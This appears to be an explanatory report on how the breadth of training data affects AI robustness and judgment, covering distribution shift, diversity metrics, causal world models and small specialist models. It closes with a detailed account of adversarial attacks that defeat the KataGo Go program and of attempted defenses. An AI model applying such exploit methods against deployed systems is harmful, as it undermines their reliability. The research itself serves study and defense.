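# How the breadth of training data affects judgment and robustness in AI models

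## What do breadth, narrow training and judgment mean?

What an AI model can do depends heavily on the examples it learns from. A program trained only on chess positions can play chess and nothing else, while a language model trained on a large part of the public web can discuss both chess and tax law. The breadth of training data is the number of different kinds of content and situations it covers. A common view is that breadth makes a model more robust, meaning that it still performs well when inputs differ from the training data. Breadth may also improve a model's judgment, which is its ability to give a sensible answer when a question leaves things unstated. Strong models get excellent test results but also fail in strange ways, so it matters how far this view is true.

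Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models pass very hard tests but make mistakes on simple work. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer complains about the second bug, the model brings back the first. Sutskever concluded that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

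Sutskever compared current models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought current models were a more extreme case of the first, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them. He suspected that developers also choose practice tasks with the public tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

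Patel saw two ways to respond. Developers could widen the range of practice tasks until it includes things like building a good application, or they could look for a way of learning in which practice on one task improves performance on others. Only the first relies on breadth, and Sutskever's remarks give some reason to doubt that breadth is enough. He recalled that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, although a small child spends most of its time at home and sees very little variety. Evolution may explain that for vision, but it does not explain mathematics and programming well because they are too recent. For those, he suspects that people have a better learning method, though he declined to say what that method might be. When asked what the student with 100 hours of practice had done beforehand to become so adaptable, he said only that some people have "it".

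These claims are Sutskever's opinion about the models of late 2025, and his company is looking for a new method. He qualified them within days. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements, though "something important" will still be missing. Experiments can test his opinion, because if narrow training causes the failures, broader training should reduce them, including on tasks that weren't part of the training.

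### Three stages of training

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the true next token more probable. The model's world knowledge is the facts and everyday regularities that its weights come to store. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without example answers to copy, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An environment is a task setting with its own rules and scoring.

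*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training step for one family of models, so the proportions are public. The models were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. The remaining steps were fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. For the larger model, training through the long-document stage took about 47 days, and the remaining steps took about nine. Other developers may divide their effort differently. Sutskever, based on what people write on Twitter, believes companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. That would matter for breadth, because pretraining takes in nearly everything, whereas somebody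 has to design each reinforcement learning environment.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, with the same frequencies, and out-of-distribution if it differs in some systematic way. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, state formally that nothing has shifted if the joint probability P(x, y) of an input x and its correct answer y is the same in training and in use. Any systematic difference is a distribution shift, and it can arise in several ways.

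In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y|x), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the right label is still "dog". In a label shift, some answers become more or less common, but examples of each answer look the same as before. For example, if a program is trained to diagnose influenza using summer patients, far more of its patients will have influenza in January, but with the same symptoms.

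A concept shift is harder to handle, because the same input now has a different right answer. Temperature and time of day may predict a town's electricity demand quite well until half the households install solar panels. After that, demand at the same sunny noon is lower, and the old records don't contain the new relationship, however many or varied they are. An input may also belong to no known category, as when a program that sorts pictures into dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox. Tamang and colleagues call both cases "semantic" or "concept" shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "concept shift" more clearly, only for changed answers to unchanged inputs.

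*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists one more kind, sub-population shift, where the groups in the data stay the same but their shares change. This happens, for example, when a primary school uses a speech recognizer trained mostly on adults. Suppose that 97 percent of a model's training data comes from one group and 1 percent from each of three others, and that the model is right 99 percent of the time on the large group and 60 percent on each small one. Its average accuracy on data with the same mix is about 98 percent. If the four groups are equally common in use, the average falls to about 70 percent, even though the model has not changed and its training data included every group.

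A model can also achieve a high average score by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes a well-known example from the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In popular datasets for this task, models could often give the correct label after reading only the second sentence, partly because negation words tended to mark contradictions. Test questions from the same source contain the same cue, so they don't reveal whether a model relies on it. The review also describes a problem specific to large language models. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a supposedly new question is new to the model.

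### Counting kinds instead of examples

Breadth is different from volume. Ten million photographs of dogs on grass are a large but narrow collection. Before mixing their data, Ettinger and colleagues cut their web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. Most of the discarded documents added volume but no new content.

To put a number on breadth, one can borrow from ecologists, who face the same problem with species. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe the usual solution, which is to take the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Applied to training data, with p for the share of each domain (a source or subject area), the effective number of domains is

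exp(−Σ p ln p).

With four equal domains, each p is 0.25, the sum is 1.386, and its exponential is 4. With shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the large domain contributes 0.030 to the sum and each small one 0.046. The total is 0.168 and the effective number is about 1.2, so this dataset is only slightly broader than one with a single domain. Making every domain a thousand times larger changes neither result, because the shares stay the same.

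Olmo 3's data mixture shows both the use and the weakness of this measure. Web pages make up 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic documents 13.6 percent and program code 6.9 percent, with mathematical web pages, papers in LaTeX and encyclopedias sharing the small remainder. These six sources have an effective number of 2.2. The pool from which the developers drew had an effective number of about 1.6, so their mixing did broaden the data by this measure. But they also sorted the web pages into 24 topics. If those topics had equal shares and each counted as a domain, the same mixture would score about 25. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that no precise definition of a domain exists, so neither figure is wrong, but an effective number means little unless one knows how its author defined the domains.

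A second choice is how much weight to give rare material. The entropy formula belongs to a family of measures that ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in this weighting. For shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, a plain count gives 4, the entropy formula gives 1.2, and the next member of the family, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 1.06. It is unclear which suits a language model. Encyclopedias make up only 0.04 percent of the Olmo 3 mixture and barely affect its effective number, but they still supply 2.5 billion tokens, from which a model may learn a good deal.

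The formula also ignores how different the domains are from one another. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use an older scheme that divides diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the data fills them) and disparity (how different the categories are). In one test, they take 50 equally large categories and change only how these cluster, from ten families of related categories to 50 unrelated ones. The effective number is 50 throughout. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score fixes this by accounting for the similarity between items. For example, four equally large groups of identical items, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two groups, score about 2.9 instead of 4. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this method to the rest of the Hill family.

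The effective number still depends on how someone defines similarity. A collection of photographs of 50 dog breeds, all taken in daylight, has an effective number of 50 if similarity is defined by breed, but 1 if it is defined by lighting. For a camera that must find dogs at night, the lighting figure is the relevant one. No general measure of breadth shows which differences matter for a task, so a high score is at most a hint that a model will be robust.

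In practice, researchers measure diversity less strictly than this. Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found that the two most common families of measures are counts of kinds and average distances between items, while measures of balance alone are rare. Half of the measures did not fit the scheme of variety, balance and disparity. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) cites a tally of over 100 different measures and uses entropy because its properties are well understood. Two studies that describe their data as diverse may well be using the word in different senses.

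### Three ways to be narrow

Narrow training is training on one task, domain, style or kind of reward. It can happen at different stages of a model's development, and its effects may depend on the stage.

Some systems are narrow from the start. Sutskever recalled the old complaint that chess programs could beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. Such a program has no world knowledge to fall back on when a situation goes beyond its rules.

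Other models are trained on broad data first and narrow data later, as when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on customer complaints to a single bank. The model had general knowledge before fine-tuning, so if it now gives foolish answers about other subjects, the likely cause is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training. The model may also still have the knowledge but have stopped using it.

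A model can also know about many things while its training rewards only one kind of success. Ettinger and colleagues trained some variants of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly after the base stages, one with rewards for mathematics alone and another with rewards for code alone. The practice problems for these variants were narrow too, but a developer could pose questions from every subject and still reward only a match with a short final answer. The score would then not depend on whether the model had noticed a doubtful assumption on the way. Sutskever's guess, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded". The hope is that narrow training will transfer, meaning that it will improve the model on kinds of task that were not part of the training, as when practice in mathematics helps with reasoning about something else.

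The remedy depends on the kind of narrowness. More varied pretraining could supply knowledge that a model lacks, but it may do little for a model that already has the knowledge and has learned from its rewards to ignore it.

### Making judgment measurable

Researchers can test robustness by keeping the task the same, changing the inputs and comparing the scores. Judgment is harder to test because the difficulty lies in what the question leaves out. Patel observed that a model could become superhuman at coding competitions without gaining better judgment about how to improve an existing codebase. A competition problem normally states what counts as success, while a codebase's maintainers have preferences they never wrote down.

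Researchers therefore build questions with a known gap or conflict. A question may have an unstated constraint, as when someone who has to get a wardrobe across town asks whether to take the bus, which is cheaper and faster, or hire a van. The model should recognize that the wardrobe will not fit on the bus. Another question may lack a premise, such as one that asks when a train will arrive but gives only its departure time and speed. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying what is missing, instead of guessing. Abstention is also right when the question is complete but the model cannot know the answer, such as what a stranger had for breakfast. Unfamiliar dilemmas test how a model weighs competing considerations. For example, a volunteer at a food bank that is running short discovers that a regular visitor has lied about her income. This dilemma has no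 answer key, so graders have to look at which considerations the answer addresses, or at whether the advice changes when they alter a detail that should not matter.

Combining such results into one score requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is, which depends on how the model will be used. Suppose 20 of 100 questions can't be answered because they lack a necessary premise. One model answers all 100, getting 72 of the 80 answerable questions right and inventing answers to the other 20. A more cautious model declines those 20 and also 16 that it could have answered, and gets 60 of the remaining 64 right. The first model scores higher if only correct answers count, 72 to 60. The cautious model scores higher if declining an unanswerable question also counts as correct, 80 to 72. A hospital pharmacy would have good reason to prefer the cautious model, because an invented answer could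 harm a patient.

Even a fair score doesn't show why a model failed. A model that recommends the bus for transporting a wardrobe may not know how large a wardrobe is, or it may know but fail to use that fact. Broader training data is an obvious way to supply missing knowledge, but it is much less certain to help a model use what it already knows.

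## Why should broader data make a model more robust?

Besides supplying knowledge that a model lacks, varied data can change which cues it relies on. Suppose a program has to tell sheep from goats in photographs, with equal numbers of each. One cue is the tail, which usually hangs down on a sheep and points up on a goat. Because many of the photographs are blurred, the tail indicates the right animal only 80 percent of the time in every setting. The other cue is the background. In setting A, goats mostly stand on rock and sheep on grass, so the rule "rock means goat" is right 90 percent of the time. In setting C, the pattern is reversed, and the rule is right only 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that among goats in one setting, a misleading tail is equally common on rock and on grass.

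For every 100 photographs from each setting, the cues then work out like this:

| | Setting A | Setting C |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 72 | 8 |
| Only the background right | 18 | 2 |
| Only the tail right | 8 | 72 |
| Both cues wrong | 2 | 18 |

For a program trained only on A, the best rule is to follow the background, because when the cues disagree, the background is right 18 times and the tail only 8. This rule scores 90 percent in A but 10 percent in C, and a million more photographs from A would not change which rule is best.

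If a share c of the training photographs comes from C, the background is right with probability 0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c, or 0.9 − 0.8c, which falls to 0.8 when c is 0.125. Once C makes up more than 12.5 percent of the data, the best rule follows the tail and scores 80 percent in both settings, so the program loses ten points in A and gains seventy in C. Too much of C causes the opposite problem. Above 87.5 percent, the background is wrong more than 80 percent of the time, and the best rule is to predict the opposite of what it suggests.

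Variation helps only if it breaks the misleading correlation. Photographs from a setting B, with new breeds, seasons and cameras, would make the data broader by most measures, but if B's goats also stand on rock, the best rule stays the same. A dataset can also include every relevant setting and still favor the shortcut if too little of it comes from C. If the tail is right with probability s and the background with probability b in A and 1 − b in C, the tail becomes the better cue when C's share of the data exceeds (b − s)/(2b − 1). When b is 0.9, that threshold is 25 percent for a tail that is right 70 percent of the time and 37.5 percent for one that is right 60 percent of the time.

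The calculation also assumes that the program cannot tell the settings apart. If the fences in C looked different, the best rule would use that difference to follow the background in A and reverse it in C, scoring 90 percent in both. In a new setting where the background carried no information, that rule would do no better than chance, while a rule based on the tail would still be right 80 percent of the time.

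### When the training data leave the choice open

In this example, the training data from A favor the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and give a medical case. A program for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, so a program had to use the ink to be as accurate as possible on such images. But the ink would be missing in practice, when the program was supposed to help with the diagnosis.

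D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different problem, underspecification, which arises when a training procedure could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the tail and the background were both right 100 percent of the time in A. A model that follows the tail and one that follows the background would get the same perfect score, and an arbitrary choice such as the random starting weights could determine which one the developer gets. To look for this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such choices and tested them on unusual inputs. Models with equal scores on ordinary data differed on these tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

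More varied data fixes this problem more easily than it fixes a structural failure. Because both cues are perfect in A, the threshold in the formula is zero, so in principle even a few photographs from C are enough to make the tail the better rule, without reducing accuracy in A. In practice, a model may learn slowly from rare examples or memorize them as exceptions.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The paper predates current language models. Experiments, including later ones on image models and on the number of training environments, have to test whether broader data prevents models from relying on shortcuts.

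### What a robust agent must have learned

Breaking one shortcut protects a model against one kind of change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, show that an agent that copes with a very large set of changes must have learned a causal model. Such a model records which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to work out what happens when something outside the system changes one of them. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the agent's expected score and the best achievable one. They prove that if an agent's regret stays below some bound across a large enough set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The reconstruction is exact at zero regret, and for small regret the errors in its probabilities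 grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an observer in the sheep-and-goats case knows how reliable the background is in each setting but knows nothing about tails. The observer tells a perfect program what share of the photographs comes from C and watches which cue it follows. The program switches from the background to the tail at 12.5 percent. At that share, the background is right 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 80 percent of the time, so the tail must be right 80 percent of the time too. Richens and Everitt use mixtures of changes in a similar way to recover all the variables that influence the score, including ones the agent never observes directly. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition by working backwards from the score. The agent must know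 how the immediate causes of the score affect it, then what affects those causes, and so on.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under every "local" change to every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing it at one value or shifting every object in an image by the same distance. The best decision must depend on the environment, because otherwise one fixed policy could succeed everywhere without any knowledge of the environment. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which is true of labeling a photograph but not of driving a car. The theorem covers "almost all" environments, leaving out finely tuned exceptions, such as those where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average.

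The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect the change itself needs at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes one of the theorem's restrictions by extending it to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

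The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust and shows what it must contain, so it does not show that broad data produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot do so if its data fit several causal models equally well. For instance, records from a single hospital may show exactly how often a disease and a symptom occur together without showing which causes the other. Records from a place where something had made the disease more common could help, because the symptom should also be more common there if the disease causes it. This is an argument for variation that distinguishes one causal explanation from another.

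Even the right causal model doesn't always help a learner adapt faster. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) compared a model that had the direction of causation right with one that had it backwards. The cause and the effect each had 20 possible values. When the researchers changed how often each value of the cause occurred, the correct model had to update 20 parameters and the backward model 420, and the correct model adapted faster. When they changed the effect instead, the backward model was sometimes faster. This refuted an earlier conjecture that the correct model always adapts fastest. In one of the two ways they generated data, though, the correct model was still faster on average across both kinds of change.

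### New goals and new environments

An agent may also need to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for this case. Here a world model means the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Their agent receives goals made up of a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal of up to n steps, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine each probability P in the world model with an error of at most

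√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best one, the maximum error is 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.014 when n is 5,001. So even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate world model if it can handle long enough sequences.

The method again relies on a switch between choices. Suppose a robot may push a sticky door 50 times. It can meet its goal either by pressing a red button first and then having the door open at most k times, or by pressing a blue button first and then having it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If the door opens on 70 percent of pushes, the robot switches from blue to red when k reaches about 35, which is 70 percent of 50.

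Richens and colleagues also found an exception. An agent whose goals all concern the next step can act perfectly without having learned anything about these probabilities, because a single policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which applies to single decisions that the agent has to adjust each time the environment changes.

In tests with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, agents with more training experience could handle longer goals, and the researchers recovered more accurate world models from them. All of these agents failed completely on some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random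 and to environments they see only in part. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) similarly examines what an agent must keep in memory.

The comparison between the two theorems matters more for training breadth than these refinements do. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent may know exactly how two quantities will change together after each of its actions, and so reach any goal involving them, without knowing which of the two causes the other. If something outside the system then changes one of them, the agent can't tell whether the other will change too. So an agent trained on many tasks in one simulated office shouldn't be expected to cope with an office that is run differently. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses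 the model to plan.

### What happens when researchers vary only the breadth?

Testing whether varied data leads training to a robust solution requires changing the variety while holding the amount of data fixed. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) does this with artificial text made of two streams. The factual stream consists of 100 fixed pairs of tokens, comparable to "France" and "Paris". The statistical stream consists of ten templates, each a random process that generates filler tokens and leaves two places for the tokens of a fact. Diversity is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training, and it ranges from one in ten to nine in ten. Every fact and every template appears about equally often at any level of diversity, so only the number of fact-template combinations changes.

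The researchers trained small language models on this text and tested them on facts in templates where those facts had never appeared. Given the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a pair, a model had to produce the second token in the right place. Every model eventually reached perfect accuracy on familiar combinations of fact and template, but models took longer to learn the facts when diversity was high. On new combinations, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates mostly made severe errors, and further training did not fix them. However, when facts occupied the same places in every template, low diversity only delayed learning.

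The best level of diversity depended on how long the models were trained. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall in new templates, because highly diverse data had slowed learning too much. By 16,000 steps, the high-diversity models had caught up. Low-diversity models remained almost perfect on familiar combinations while failing on new ones. High-diversity models that did badly early on did badly on both, which suggests they just needed more training.

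Behnia and colleagues then tried to repair a low-diversity model. They froze everything except its last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a prediction, and retrained that layer on highly diverse data. Performance barely improved, so the problem was in the features. In the reverse experiment, a new last layer trained on low-diversity data worked perfectly with features from a high-diversity model. When the researchers let those features change too during the low-diversity training, the features got worse. Retraining only the last layer was therefore not a substitute for variety earlier in training, though these results don't show that retraining the whole network on varied data would fail.

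They also explain the failure in a way that fits D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification. At every level of diversity, one of the solutions that best fit the training data also works in new templates, but training is less likely to find it when diversity is low.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a threshold in the number of training tasks. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, and each output was the sum of the inputs weighted by those numbers, plus some noise. The model saw up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different tasks and kept the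 total number of training sequences at 128 million.

A model can compare the examples with its training tasks and blend the tasks that fit, or it can use ridge regression, a general method that works for any list of numbers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the blending method and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of data without adding tasks. With about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra data moved the models further from ridge regression and so made them worse at new tasks. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed and extra data made them better. In a smaller model, this reversal came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold for the reversal roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list, so it grew more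 slowly than the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially.

The sheep-and-goats calculation assumed that a program finds the best rule for its training data, but above the threshold these models didn't. They learned something closer to ridge regression, even though the blending method would still have fitted the training tasks slightly better. Raventós and colleagues suspect that the training process itself favors certain solutions. If so, a model could learn the general method even when it isn't the best fit, as long as the data is broad enough to make it fit nearly as well.

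Both experiments tested only mild novelty. Behnia and colleagues recombined known facts with known templates, and Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones. Neither tested a change like the one from A to C, where a once-reliable cue becomes misleading. The threshold figures also don't carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, so a developer can't tell whether a training collection contains 16,000 tasks or 32,000.

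## What can systems trained on one task do, and where do they break?

A tiny system trained on a single task can do that task very well. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained networks with 5 to 19 million weights only on puzzles. DeepSeek R1, one of the language models in her comparison, has 671 billion weights. Her Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and repeatedly corrects a draft answer. It takes in the puzzle, the draft and a block of intermediate numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each cycle, it updates the scratch paper six times and then the answer once. Each round has three cycles, and the model runs for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has.

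Jolicoeur-Martineau trained versions of her model on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and tested them on 423,000 others. The best version solved 87.4 percent after less than 36 hours of training on one graphics processor. Another version, trained on 1,000 large mazes, solved 85.3 percent of new ones. The language models in her comparison, all from early 2025, scored zero on the mazes, and those with a known Sudoku score also scored zero on Sudoku.

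Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from two or three examples. A network with 7 million weights got 44.6 percent right, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37 percent, but behind Grok 4 at 66.7 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's report, lists the work as the winner of its paper award. General models have since moved far ahead. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a verified score of 97.5 percent for the Anthropic model of that name. The comparison is rough, because Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public puzzles and did her own scoring. The specialist's remaining advantage on ARC-AGI-1 is clearly that it needs little computing to train, about three days on four graphics processors.

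The small training sets are also less narrow than they look. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku that still obeyed the rules, and she recolored, rotated, flipped and shifted the ARC puzzles. This helps because it breaks any link between the answer and things that don't matter, such as a shape's color. But a person has to know in advance what doesn't matter, which is easy for Sudoku and hard for most work. For ARC, the final answer was the most common one across 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) links the strong results to this heavy use of altered copies, the round-by-round correction in training and the final vote. Analyses cited in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) attribute the scores of the model's predecessor mainly to the outer loop of repeated correction.

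The network's design is also specialized. The version that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even when trained on them. Adding layers lowered the Sudoku network's accuracy to 79.5 percent, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on scarce data. None of this is a drawback for a developer who only needs to solve Sudoku. Nobody can use a Sudoku network to write a phishing email, and a few lines of code can check its answers. The task also needs no judgment in this report's sense, because the rules and starting digits fully specify the answer.

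### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Board games are also fully specified, but the opponent chooses many of the situations a program faces. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

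KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it. It learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to match the search's move choices and to predict the winner. Search strength is measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the search evaluates for each move.

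Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the weights and could only make legal moves. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, then trained a new attacker, which found what they call the cyclic attack.

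In a typical game, KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the attacker, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, white began a small square group that by normal standards could not survive. Elsewhere white mostly stayed near the edges and left the center to black. Black's stones enclosed the square group and joined up around it in a ring. From move 74, white slowly surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves. Throughout, black could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it didn't make them. White's move 189 closed the last way out, and black lost the ring and therefore the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

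The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each at its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

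The attacking program beats KataGo but is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. It wins against KataGo by reaching a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

Other programs misjudge these positions too. Without any further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. People can use the method more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot a huge handicap of nine free stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

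The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. When Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing one or two stones, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position completely differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, and that these groups are normally very rare.

### Three attempts at a defense

If rarity is the problem, adding ring positions to the training should help. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022. At first they started about 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a player was carrying out the cyclic attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting system, along with two defenses of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

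After training on the extra positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against KataGo's December 2023 version, and it won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. A different attacker exploited a new weakness with what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The exchange brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. After KataGo's developer added examples of both new attacks to the training, another attacker succeeded with a larger, oblong ring.

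Their own first defense was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. But the final attacker still won 59 percent of games against the final version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the original version beat it in 66 percent of games.

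The other defense changed the architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points, and Wu had proposed that the network might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program reached the level of top human players, by their estimate. At only 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of games to the original attacker, which had not trained against it. An attacker trained further against the new program won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits.

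| Program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

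The defenses did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games once the defended program used 4,096 visits, and the gift attack also weakened with more search. The vision transformer's figure of 467 percent is high partly because that program had little training and partly because it includes the compute used to train the original attacker.

New attackers still won because each defense taught KataGo to handle particular rings, not to judge rings in general. To a human player, every ring poses the same problem and has the same solution, which is to capture the stones inside before the ring is captured. The attackers won by making small changes to the ring's size, its location and the shape of the stones inside. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training defenders against known ones, which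 limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from.

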